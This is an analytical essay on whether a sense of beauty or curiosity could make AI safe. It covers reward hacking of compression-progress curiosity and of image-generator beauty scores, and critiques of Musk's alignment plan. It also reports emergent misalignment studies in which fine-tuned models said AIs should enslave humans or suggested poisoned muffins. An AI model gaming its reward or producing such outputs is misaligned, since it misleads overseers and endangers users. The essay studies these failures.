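The weights would rule out the tricks described so far, but a system could still hide regularities inside the things that count. It could generate a million portraits whose noses, eyes and hair all depended on one secret seed. Every picture would be a face, and revealing the seed would suddenly make the collection very short to describe. To exclude this, the designers would have to say which regularities in faces are worth learning, which is close to the question the formula was supposed to answer.

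Looks adds that people prefer experiences that spread their rewards out. He connects this with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward r that comes in t days feels worth r/(1 + t). Someone who discounts this way takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 is 7.5. With both rewards delayed by ten more days, they prefer the 15, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. Such a person may spoil a pleasure by taking it too fast, and so may value a complex painting that can only be understood slowly. This plausibly qualifies Schmidhuber's account of human taste, but it wouldn't stop the device, which could release many short streams one at a time.

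### Whether the drive can be made safe

Schmidhuber meant curiosity to serve other goals, so he did not mistake compression for everything worth having. The objection still applies to the drive itself, because his simplest design adds the curiosity reward to the external one. If a theorem earned 10,000 points and took a day, while the device earned nearly a million in a minute, the agent would neglect its theorems. Designers could make theorems worth more than any amount of compression, but the drive is intended for worlds where external rewards are very rare, and the agent would go back to its device between theorems.

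A limited agent, such as a small robot in a laboratory, would probably never think of the trick. But almost every computer has encryption software, and an agent could discover the reward by accident, for example by downloading a locked archive and later finding the password. A more capable agent is likely to discover it sooner. Limited ability therefore only delays the problem, and the designers may conclude from the delay that there is no problem.

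If the designers instead capped the reward at 10,000 bits a day, the agent would have time for other work, but it would have no reason to earn those bits through physics when the device is quicker. A cap on reward also doesn't necessarily limit effort. MIRI's example is a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The robot may keep pouring, because more water very slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full.

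Having the system stop at a good enough option is better than capping its reward, because it then no longer searches for extremes. Arbital calls this mild optimisation and recommends combining it with other measures, because an option that scores well enough on the stated objective may still be bad. The device, for example, would pass almost any threshold for bits saved.

Using compression progress only as a search guide answers the objection. A theorem prover could use it to decide which lemma to try next, while its designers rewarded only valid proofs of the theorems they had asked for. An encrypted stream proves none of those theorems, so the prover would earn no reward for making one. It might still waste hours on pseudorandom sequences, but a time limit on each line of search would keep that in check. The answer fails if training also rewards the prover for finding things that score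 highly on compression progress, because compression progress is then an objective again.

### The same weakness in learned measures

According to Arbital, a complicated learned objective may also have its maximum somewhere nobody expected, so replacing the formula with a reward model trained on human judgements may not solve the problem.

A simple example shows how this can happen even when the model is accurate on familiar pictures. Suppose people's liking for a picture equals 4s − s², where s is the strength of its colours. A reward model trained mostly on pictures with s below 1 learns 4s − s²/2 instead. For s up to 1, the two formulas differ by at most half a point.

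| Colour strength | People's liking | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

An image generator that starts with a score of 1 and trains on the model's scores improves until its score reaches 2. After that, its score keeps rising while people like its pictures less and less. This is over-optimisation, and no one could tell from the scores when it had begun.

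Researchers have seen two common results when image generators are trained to maximise a measure of beauty, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) traces both to experiments from 2023. In semantic collapse, the pictures no longer show anything recognisable. In diversity collapse, the generator gives nearly the same picture every time.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator, Janus-Pro, on HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, and separately on two measures of whether a picture contains what the user asked for. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and colours too saturated to look real. Scores for general appeal rose, but the pictures became worse at showing the requested objects in the right places. After about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 training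 steps, the measurements began to collapse.

Every reward tested, including those unrelated to beauty, led to malformed pictures. These included tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with the head of a bear.

To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs of pictures, each with one well-formed picture and one that people had labelled as malformed. Aesthetic Score, a predictor from LAION, scored the malformed picture higher in 118 pairs, which is somewhat worse than guessing and unlikely to be due to chance. HPS did so in 94, about the same as guessing. ImageReward did better, with 62 mistakes and 7 ties. Training a generator on the first two would therefore have done little to discourage extra arms, and would have somewhat encouraged them if they came with brighter colours.

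*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports similar biases, towards bright light, strong contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. The models presumably learned to reward these features because people often like them. In one of the paper's examples, training on HPSv3 produced a picture that scored highly but didn't match details of the request.

Scores from other AI models can't establish what people think of the results. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines the failure as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse, so the most direct evidence comes from human judges. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used human evaluation to compare image generators with and without a training method called Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore lowered image quality, although PickScore is a model of human preferences. Training on a reward for readable lettering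 also made the images less attractive.

### Which remedies worked

Hong and colleagues first combined HPS with an object detector that checks for the objects the user requested. They then added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model they had tuned on about 200 pictures to recognise malformed ones. GPT-4o graded the results from the larger version of Janus-Pro on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Matches request | Realism | Beauty |
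|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures more beautiful but less realistic. The object detector restored the realism, but Hong and colleagues still found over-saturated colours and malformed objects. ArtifactReward improved realism more but reduced beauty somewhat, a drop they attributed to less exaggerated colour. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so training on an imperfect score can still help a generator with a lot of room for improvement.

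ArtifactReward scored the unflawed picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the next best. That figure may be inflated if the pairs overlap with the pictures used to tune ArtifactReward. It is also a learned measure that misses some flaws, and a generator trained for long enough to maximise its score might produce those flaws.

Collecting more votes doesn't seem to be enough. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about five million comparisons of pictures from more than 100 generators. Its developers removed careless voters and varied the pictures' brightness and contrast so that the model would depend less on those qualities. They still added checks for requested and unwanted content, and a separate penalty for tricks they had seen the generator use. They evidently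 didn't trust the votes alone, though this doesn't prove that the penalty was necessary.

Other researchers make the measure harder to exploit. AutoRubric-T2I replaces the single score with written rules that a model checks one at a time. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) gives different rewards at different steps of producing a picture, so that the generator can't use the same shortcut throughout. *The Image as Its Own Reward* uses an adversarial reward, which changes during training in response to the generator. People thought its pictures looked better than Flow-GRPO's, but some bias remained, and training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality.

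The strongest evidence that collapse is not inevitable comes from methods that limit what the system can change. A typical image generator turns random noise into a picture, so designers can leave the generator unchanged and search for better starting noise. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) did this for up to 800 training steps, with an aesthetic score as the objective. The eight pictures it made for each request kept 99.2 per cent of their original variety on one measure and 99.7 per cent on another.

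*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) also found no loss of variety when it steered pictures towards a higher aesthetic score. In a test on 1,000 requests with PickScore as the target, its method scored 0.266, against 0.244 for the better of two rival methods. Its untargeted HPSv2 scores also rose, but its aesthetic scores were slightly lower than the rivals'.

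These results show that a system can increase a measure of beauty without always making the same picture. They don't show that people liked the pictures more, since the scores came from other reward models, which may make the same mistakes as the target. In Arbital's schema, searching over noise leaves U as flawed as before but makes Π_M much smaller. The system can choose only among pictures the original generator could already make, and few of those are likely to be extreme.

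*It's Never Too Late* (2026) combines this with a form of mild optimisation. Its method adjusts the noise to make a set of pictures more varied and stops when the variety reaches a target. In one version, if a picture's quality score falls below a threshold, it also returns that picture to its last acceptable state. A threshold works better here than it would for the encryption device because the original generator already makes mostly reasonable pictures.

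### Specifying a taste or maximising it

Maximising a measure of taste is the main danger, whether designers wrote the measure or a model learned it. A perfect measure would be safe to maximise, but people disagree about beauty, so it isn't clear what a perfect measure would match. When the measure is imperfect, a system that searches harder and over more options is more likely to find something that scores well for the wrong reasons.

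Specification still matters, because a worse measure goes wrong sooner. A designer who wants to maximise something also has a reason to prefer a formula that people can examine, even if a reward model predicts their choices better. Yudkowsky could find the flaw in Schmidhuber's objective by thinking about it, whereas Hong and colleagues had to train a generator and look at its pictures.

Anyone can see a third arm in a picture and stop the training. An equivalent fault in a 500-page proof would be much harder to spot, and people who relied on the score to judge the proof's elegance might never find it. Designers should therefore keep some human judgements out of training and use them to decide when to stop.

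## Whether a machine's sense of beauty would match ours and make it value people

Some people hope a sense of beauty would help make AI safe. In November 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity are the three most important things for AI. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he predicted a great future if AI values all three. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) quotes the same remarks, along with his warning that a powerful technology can be destructive.

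Musk gave reasons for two of the three. He said that a system forced to believe falsehoods will reach bad conclusions, and gave the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk tells it, HAL had orders to take its crew to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, so it decided to deliver them dead. He also thinks a curious system would want humanity to continue because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, and he compared this with Mars, which he called "basically a bunch of rocks".

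Musk gave no such reason for beauty. When Kamath asked what he meant by appreciating it, Musk struggled to answer, and later said that beauty is hard to describe but "you know it when you see it". OMNI uses nearly the same phrase to justify learning from human judgement. Such learning might enable a system to recognise beauty, but that doesn't explain why the system would then protect anyone. Quotewise, a quotation website, attributes a more explicit claim to Musk, that an AI which cares about truth, curiosity and beauty "will care about us", but gives no date or source.

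To get from a sense of beauty to the safety of people, the argument needs at least three premises:

1. The system's sense of what is beautiful or interesting resembles ours.
2. By that standard, people are more beautiful or interesting than anything the system could put in their place.
3. The system acts to preserve what it finds beautiful or interesting, and so keeps people alive and well.

A machine could share our sense of beauty without finding people beautiful, and it could find people beautiful without valuing them. For example, a hunter may agree with everyone else that a stag is magnificent and admire it more than any other animal in the forest, yet still shoot it for its antlers.

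### Deutsch's argument from flowers

If beauty is objective, a machine might discover it as it might discover arithmetic, whatever its origins. The physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues for objective beauty in *The Beginning of Infinity*, using flowers as his example:

1. A flower has to attract insects, which belong to a very different species. Animals of the same species can rely on signals that their shared genes equip them to recognise, but a flower and an insect have no such shared code.
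2. The signal therefore has to be easy for the insects to recognise and hard for other plants to imitate.
3. Deutsch proposes that evolution met this need with patterns that are attractive by an objective standard.
4. This would explain why people find flowers beautiful, although most flowers did not evolve to attract people.

He thinks human artists have a similar task, because two people's ideas differ so much that an artist also has to reach minds very unlike their own. An AI system would be another mind with very different ideas.

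Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from a reliable signal to an objective standard. Some flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting meat, which disgusts people. Deutsch could reply that these plants copy a signal the flies already follow, so they never had to create a new one. But many flowers that people admire also have ultraviolet markings, which bees can see and people can't, so bees and people are not responding to quite the same pattern.

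People may also have their own reasons for liking flowers. Flowers are colourful and symmetrical, they show where fruit may grow later, and gardeners have bred them for centuries to suit human tastes. Insects and people are both drawn to flowers, which is some evidence that taste can cross species. It is much weaker evidence that taste would extend to a machine, because insects and people are both animals that use their eyes to find food in sunlight.

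Even if Deutsch is right, his example doesn't support Musk's argument much, because a bee that shares our attraction to roses still doesn't care about the gardener.

### Models that represent beautiful pictures alike

Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, looks for objective beauty inside AI models. He starts from Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that different models represent the world more similarly as they improve, because they all model the same reality. A representation here is a long list of numbers that a model computes for a picture. Pictures that the model treats as similar get similar lists.

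Rusnak took photographs from a large collection called Aesthetic Visual Analysis, which he divided by their ratings into aesthetic, unaesthetic and ambiguous. He then compared DINOv2-Large, a model trained on pictures alone, with two families of CLIP models, trained on pictures paired with text. His measure, mutual nearest neighbours, works as follows:

1. Take one photograph and find the photographs closest to it according to DINOv2.
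2. Find the photographs closest to it according to a CLIP model.
3. Count how many appear on both lists. If each list has ten photographs and three are on both, the overlap is 0.3.
4. Average the overlap across many photographs.

The overlap was higher for aesthetic photographs than for unaesthetic or ambiguous ones. Within a single model, aesthetic photographs were more similar to one another than unaesthetic ones were, and this difference grew with the model's size and performance. When Rusnak compared the models layer by layer, the middle layers matched best, which he takes as a sign that the models form abstract concepts there. He presents all these results as graphs and does not state how large the differences are, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size.

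He concludes that beauty has a real basis in the world and isn't only a product of culture. DINOv2 learned without captions, so it could not have picked up the concept of beauty from what people write. He argues that if it still arranges beautiful pictures much as CLIP does, both models must have found a structure in the pictures themselves.

A simpler explanation is that good photographs are easier to interpret. A photograph can get a low rating because it is blurred, dark, crooked or cluttered, and two models may well disagree about what a dark blur resembles, but they are less likely to disagree about a sharp picture of a mountain at sunset. The highly rated photographs Goree examined were overwhelmingly landscapes and flowers, so the models may also be agreeing about subjects rather than beauty. Researchers could check by comparing admired and disliked photographs of the same subjects,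 all equally sharp.

The training data pose a deeper problem. The models learned from different collections, but people took the photographs in both, as Rusnak himself emphasises. People mostly photograph what they find worth looking at, upload the better results and share the best of those, so human taste has filtered the pictures before any model sees them. Rusnak also says that human intentions shape every part of a deep learning system. He therefore holds that beauty has an objective basis which reaches models partly through people. This is coherent, but his experiment cannot distinguish it from the view that both models absorbed photographers' habits. A better test would train models on pictures nobody chose, such as hourly shots from cameras pointed in random directions.

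Musk's argument doesn't require beauty to be objective, since a system that had absorbed our taste would share it. But if the resemblance between its taste and ours comes from human photographs, it could fade in systems that learn mainly from their own experience, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect self-improving systems to do. More learning should strengthen the resemblance if it comes from the nature of the world instead.

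Neither explanation covers what a system wants. DINOv2 turns pictures into numbers and has no aims for those pictures. A spam filter represents spam accurately in order to delete it. Rusnak does link representing beauty to pursuing it. He argues that beauty is one of the aims of human culture, so machines trained on what people make should come to approximate that aim too. Musk would need this claim to be true, but the overlap between two lists of photographs does not test it.

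### Where people and language models agree

Asking people and models about the same pictures is a more direct way to compare their tastes. In their study of interoception, Abe and two co-authors used answers from 511 Japanese-speaking participants, who had each judged 18 photographs from a set of 347, with at least 12 people judging each photograph. Participants rated its beauty from 1 to 9, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers then asked similar questions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

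On beauty, the models' average ratings followed people's closely in one respect. The line that best fitted the results was

AI rating = 0.97 × human rating + 1.36

On the fitted line, the models' ratings were about 1.2 points higher than people's across the range: a photograph that people rated 4 would get about 5.2 from the models, and one that people rated 6 would get about 7.2. The line doesn't show how far individual photographs fell from it. Both groups' ratings depended most on whether a photograph's content was likeable and whether people would want to share it, and less on composition, light or colour.

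Both people and models associated beauty with joy, admiration and satisfaction, and ugliness with disgust, anxiety and confusion. Unlike people, the models also strongly linked beauty with awe and entrancement. The researchers suggest that people associate awe partly with fear, whereas the models may have learned to link awe with beauty from writing about aesthetics. The models also kept choosing the same few emotions, such as calmness, interest and relief, and hardly ever chose guilt or triumph. Some of that difference may be due to the number of answers, since hundreds of people took part and each model answered at most five times per photograph.

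People and the models differed most in bodily feelings. When people found a photograph more beautiful, a larger share of the sensation they reported was in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed such a link. In most of the models' responses, beauty was not linked to the upper abdomen, but photographs rated as more beautiful came with less reported sensation in the hands and feet.

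Abe and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' lack of a body. People sense their own heartbeat and stomach directly, but many find such feelings hard to notice or describe, and different people use different words for them. The researchers argue that even vast amounts of text may therefore contain too little information for a model to learn how these feelings work. They propose that a system would need an "interoceptive world model", a model of the body's inner state, which it might acquire from wearable sensors, simulated bodies or robots with something like internal organs.

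They also consider two other explanations. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution told Claude to avoid answers that implied it had a body or feelings, so training may have distorted some of the reports. The questions also differed slightly, because the models gave numbers for seven named body parts instead of clicking on a picture.

A model that reports a feeling in its feet presumably doesn't feel anything there, so the result shows that the models are poor at predicting what people say about their bodies. Yet the same models came fairly close to people's average beauty ratings. A system therefore seems able to predict how beautiful people will find an everyday photograph even if it can't predict where in their bodies they say they feel it.

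Feelings may matter more for what follows the judgement. A person moved by a landscape often wants to return to it, and may be upset by a plan to build on it. If bodily feeling helps connect judging with caring in people, a system could match our ratings without having that connection. Sibley's man without taste, who has worked out which vases other people call delicate, is in that position. The study did not test this, because the models only answered questions and never had to protect anything.

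### How far people agree with one another

Whether a machine's taste matches ours also depends on how much taste people have in common. In Abe's data, two people's ratings differed more from each other than a person's rating did from a model's, even though the models rated everything more than a point too high. An individual's rating was closest to the average from everyone who had rated that photograph, partly because averaging removes extremes. The models probably benefit in the same way, since they learned from text by many writers and so resemble the average person more than any particular one.

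Agreement also varies with what people are judging. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp divided ratings of facial attractiveness into shared taste, on which raters agreed, and private taste, which was consistent within one person but differed between people. The two contributed about equally. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder et al., 2016) applied his method to 95 women's ratings of 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks.

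| What people rated | Shared taste | Private taste |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 60% | 40% |
| Abstract artworks | 25% | 75% |

Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and works of art. For abstract painting at least, most of what a system would have to learn differs from person to person, even though Kant thought that someone who calls a painting beautiful asks everyone to agree.

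The comparison with GPT, Claude and Gemini used photographs of everyday subjects, so the models' success with average ratings may not carry over to art. A system could match people's taste in sunsets well, but people may disagree too much about sculpture for there to be a single human taste to match.

The high agreement about faces is also a problem for Musk's argument, because it means people share a standard by which some people rank well below others. A system that valued individuals for their beauty would have more reason to protect a film star than a plain-looking neighbour. Musk avoids this by speaking of humanity as a whole, but a system could find humanity as a whole beautiful and still not mind losing most of its members. People at their best protect one another whether or not they find each other beautiful or interesting.

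### Whether a capable mind would need curiosity

Musk also hopes that curiosity will keep people safe by leading an AI system to value them as interesting. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that a powerful AI would have human-like curiosity. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the useful work that curiosity does from the feeling that makes people do it.

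The useful work is finding things out, which people do partly because they enjoy it. A system could do it without enjoyment by estimating the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions are likely to be once it knows something. Suppose a patch of discoloured ground has a 1 per cent chance of hiding treasure worth 500, and digging costs 2. Digging is worth 500 × 0.01 − 2 = 3 on average, so the system digs. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, digging is worth −1.5 on average, so it doesn't dig.

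Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a system could decide which oddities to investigate even if it can't calculate the value of a discovery it can't foresee. It could learn from past cases which kinds tend to be worth investigating. It could then adopt a policy of checking every strange noise, and checking strange patches of ground whenever that took few resources. They also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at this. People long accepted that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students often find the true explanation of lightning boring although it is far more useful.

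Such a system would not want to acquire the feeling either. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to offering people a drug that would make them love opening car doors. People open car doors to get somewhere, and enjoying the doors for their own sake could only distract them. Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar argument about novelty. A system that wanted the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying recipes, then make the best one forever. It would explore as much as its goal required without ever getting bored.

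They list beauty among the values that people wrongly expect every intelligent mind to have. Mathematicians use their sense of beauty to make discoveries, but a theorem prover could instead learn which kinds of argument tend to work and try those first, without valuing them for their own sake. It would then use elegance only as a search guide, and would have no reason to preserve people, or even an elegant proof it no longer needed.

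Soares and Yudkowsky think a mind can be effective in an enormous number of ways. This seems to conflict with a principle Rusnak takes from Cao and Yamins, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. If so, very capable systems should grow more alike. Both claims could be true of different things. Good navigators need roughly the same chart of a coast, even if they are sailing to different places. Similarly, AI systems could come to represent the world in similar ways without their goals becoming more alike.

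Soares and Yudkowsky's argument works best against the belief that intelligence automatically brings curiosity and a sense of beauty. But Musk says he wants AI to have these values, which suggests giving them to it deliberately. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that this is possible in principle, and that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did. They imagine a system that cares about symmetry, though not in a very human way, and about code that uses memory elegantly, because such preferences were useful during training. This system would have aesthetic values, but they might give it no reason to care about people.

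Soares and Yudkowsky add that a system which began with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is less certain, because they argue elsewhere in the same piece that a system which wants only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, since there would then be fewer cubes. By the same logic, a system that valued discovery for its own sake should refuse to stop valuing it. They would answer that having a drive is different from endorsing it, since some people wish they were less curious about gossip. Designers who wanted a system's curiosity or love of beauty to last would therefore have to make the system endorse the drive as well as have it, and nobody has shown how to do so reliably.

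### What a curious system might do with people

In July 2023 Musk proposed much the same plan without beauty, saying that xAI would make its AI "maximally curious" and that such a system would favour humanity because humanity is interesting. The writer Scott Alexander replied that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan but thought it would be dangerous if it worked, noting that fruit flies rarely fare well when scientists are curious about them.

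A system that found people interesting would not necessarily treat them well. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. It might study happy people for a while, learn what it could and move on, as researchers who have built comfortable colonies for rats later went back to harsher experiments. It might decide that simulating people would teach it about them using fewer resources than leaving real ones alone. Or it might find that fingerprint formation is the least predictable thing about us, and grow a trillion fingers in vats to study it.

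An example from Musk's interview with Kamath supports Alexander's point. Musk said that when Tesla simulates driving, it looks for the most interesting cases, such as two cars about to collide head-on in bad weather on a narrow road. It has little use for straight roads on sunny days because it already has plenty of data on them. A system that judged human history the same way would rate a war as more interesting than a quiet year.

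Alexander also warns that under some definitions of curiosity, random noise would be more interesting than people. This is a fair objection to rewarding a system for finding complexity, but it doesn't apply to Schmidhuber's compression progress, which gives no reward for true noise. However, the encryption device shows that compression progress also favours something dull.

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give a system exactly the kind of curiosity they intend. Suppose trainers reward a system whenever it shows curiosity, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to pursue complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Training for a love of beauty has the same difficulty, and image generators trained on beauty scores have already produced garish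 colours and extra limbs. For now, he would rather have systems that follow orders, because people can tell them to stop.

Musk added beauty to the plan in 2025, which partly answers this problem. Someone who finds a butterfly beautiful has a reason to keep it whole, while someone who only wants information about it may take it apart. But collectors have killed many butterflies to keep them, and gardeners who love roses prune them, pull up the weaker ones and replace old varieties with better ones. A system that loved human beauty in this way might breed people, arrange them or keep only the finest, and people in its care would be safe only while nothing more beautiful was available.

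Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that Musk has since asked for more than beauty, telling *Tablet* magazine that AI should also have American values, including freedom of action and thought. This would fill a gap, since a thing can be beautiful without being free. But in 2023 he preferred curiosity to programmed morality because anyone who programs morality has to decide whose morality to use. He now accepts that the values he wants are not shared worldwide, so he faces the same question. It also arises for a sense of beauty, as the aesthetics predictor that favoured Cortès over Picasso shows.

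The experiments so far bear on only one of the three premises in Musk's argument. Rusnak and Abe both tested whether a system's judgements of pictures resemble ours. Neither tested whether models find people more interesting than whatever might replace them, or whether models protect what they rate highly.

Researchers could use a simulated world to test whether a system protects what it finds beautiful. They could give it a task that it would finish sooner by destroying an object in its way, and see whether it took the longer route more often when it rated the object as beautiful. They could then offer it a perfect copy of the object before it chose. A system that protected the original only when no copy was available would be valuing the object's appearance, and people would need it to value more than their appearance.

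## What a model's tastes reveal about its other values

A model can value beauty without caring about people, but its tastes might still show how it is likely to treat them if the training that shapes those tastes also shapes the rest of its behaviour. The main evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly across many situations after being fine-tuned (trained further on a fairly small set of examples) on narrow data.

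### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the 6,000 training examples labelled the code as insecure. They then asked the model about other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model said AIs should enslave humans and suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was fed up with their husband. It gave answers of this kind 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did.

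Most later experiments reuse eight of these questions, including what the model would wish for, how to make money quickly, and what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer for coherence and for agreement with human values. Researchers usually discard the incoherent answers and report the share of the rest that the judge scores as misaligned.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, so the effect depended on why the model was supplying flawed code as well as on the flaws themselves.

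### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training data that harm nobody can cause the same misalignment as insecure code, which can harm the person who asked for it. The idea came from models already misaligned by datasets of medical disinformation, lies, or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When Woodruff asked these models open-ended questions about visual art, music and atmospheres, they tended to prefer things that most people dislike. They were also far more willing than ordinary GPT-4.1 to state a preference.

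Woodruff then ran the experiment in the other direction:

1. Select some unpopular tastes and have another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, generate more. The prompts never mention harmful behaviour.
2. Put each taste into a short exchange. A user asks what kind of music the model likes, for example, and it answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos.
3. Fine-tune GPT-4.1 on these exchanges alone.
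4. Ask the result the questions from the original experiment.

On average, 15.9 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. The training data contained no bad advice, and its questions were open-ended, so the answers in it did not go against anything the user wanted.

To test whether the tastes' unpopularity caused the misalignment, Woodruff made a control dataset of popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly. Training on it caused notably less misalignment, so learning to state preferences does not explain the whole effect.

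Woodruff also wrote longer answers in which the model explained its taste. There were four versions, with popular or unpopular tastes stated strongly or mildly. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from patterns hidden in another model's output. Woodruff got the idea for some of the tastes from misaligned models, but Claude, which no one had trained to be misaligned, wrote the examples. The dataset also produced the effect in two unrelated models, which suggests that its visible content was the cause.

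The study is a research note from a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published on the forum LessWrong rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. It used language models to confirm that the tastes were unpopular, so it doesn't establish how many people dislike them.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the experiment in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They trained the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on unpopular tastes and found that 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, has said that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1 to 2 per cent misaligned answers on these questions. The effect therefore seems real but may be small in some models. GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are all older models, and newer ones may respond differently.

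### A character who flouts norms

One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many different characters, and fine-tuning changes which ones it imitates. People who praise out-of-tune recorders may like them, or they may enjoy annoying others. If the training examples make the character who enjoys annoying others more likely, the model will also write as that character when someone asks how to make money.

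Suppose a model starts with a weight on each of three characters, and fine-tuning updates those weights according to Bayes' theorem. For each example, it multiplies each character's weight by the probability that the character would have given that answer, then scales the weights to add up to 100 per cent.

| Character | Weight at first | Chance of praising the recorder | After one example | After two |
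|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 96% | 0.1% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Sincere eccentric | 3% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| Someone who flouts norms | 1% | 10% | 20% | 25% |

Two examples almost completely rule out the ordinary assistant. More examples would not distinguish between the other two characters, because both are equally likely to give such answers. If the character who flouts norms gave harmful answers 60 per cent of the time and the others never did, 15 per cent of the model's answers would be harmful. These hypothetical figures show how a model could become somewhat misaligned without becoming a consistent villain.

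Betley and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They fine-tuned one on insecure code in two formats. The probability of a misaligned answer was 58 per cent when the format attributed the code to an "assistant", and under 6 per cent when it attributed the same code to a second user. The model seems to have learned something about a particular speaker as well as how to write bad code.

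Harmless tastes can also identify a particular person. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model fine-tuned on 90 facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. None of the facts was harmful or identified him by itself, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. According to Qureshi's 2026 interview with Owain Evans for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, these data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

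Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside OpenAI's models. They compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that they call misaligned personas. One of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the bad behaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict which models would behave badly. They studied training on data such as bad advice, so it would be worth checking whether training on unpopular tastes strengthens the same pattern.

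A model's character also seems to depend on its fine-tuning data. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, megasilverfist fine-tuned a model to give accurate answers full of swearing. The model became rude and sometimes selfish, but mostly in harmless ways, much like a person who swears a lot. Its harmful answers resembled ordinary unpleasantness more than the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code.

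Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, conclude that the fine-tuned model has not switched to an evil character, because such a character would be evil everywhere. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The farther away a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 model-dataset combinations. Ordinary models told to act evil showed no consistent trend.

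This is evidence against a complete switch of character, but not against a partial one, since a person may be sarcastic in conversation and serious when filling in a form. Li and colleagues' comparison also used models trained on insecure code, and a direct order to be evil may work differently from a hint about someone's taste in music.

Their result does suggest that Woodruff's figure would not hold for every kind of request. In the dataset of unpopular tastes, as in those of bad advice, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data than narrower ones. The questions about wishes and dinner guests are very open-ended, so the model would probably give fewer harmful answers to narrower requests, such as translating a sentence.

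### Moral and aesthetic standards learned together

A reader of Woodruff's note suggested that models may not keep moral and aesthetic standards apart. Training adjusts the same parameters whether a model is learning what music people admire or what conduct they approve of, and nothing in training requires the model to store the two separately. If it has a single representation of answers that people would reject, training it to give such answers about music would also push it towards giving them about theft.

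This view doesn't require the model to have a character. The model would be like a student who learned from one teacher that parallel fifths and lying are both "wrong", and who starts to lie after a new teacher praises parallel fifths.

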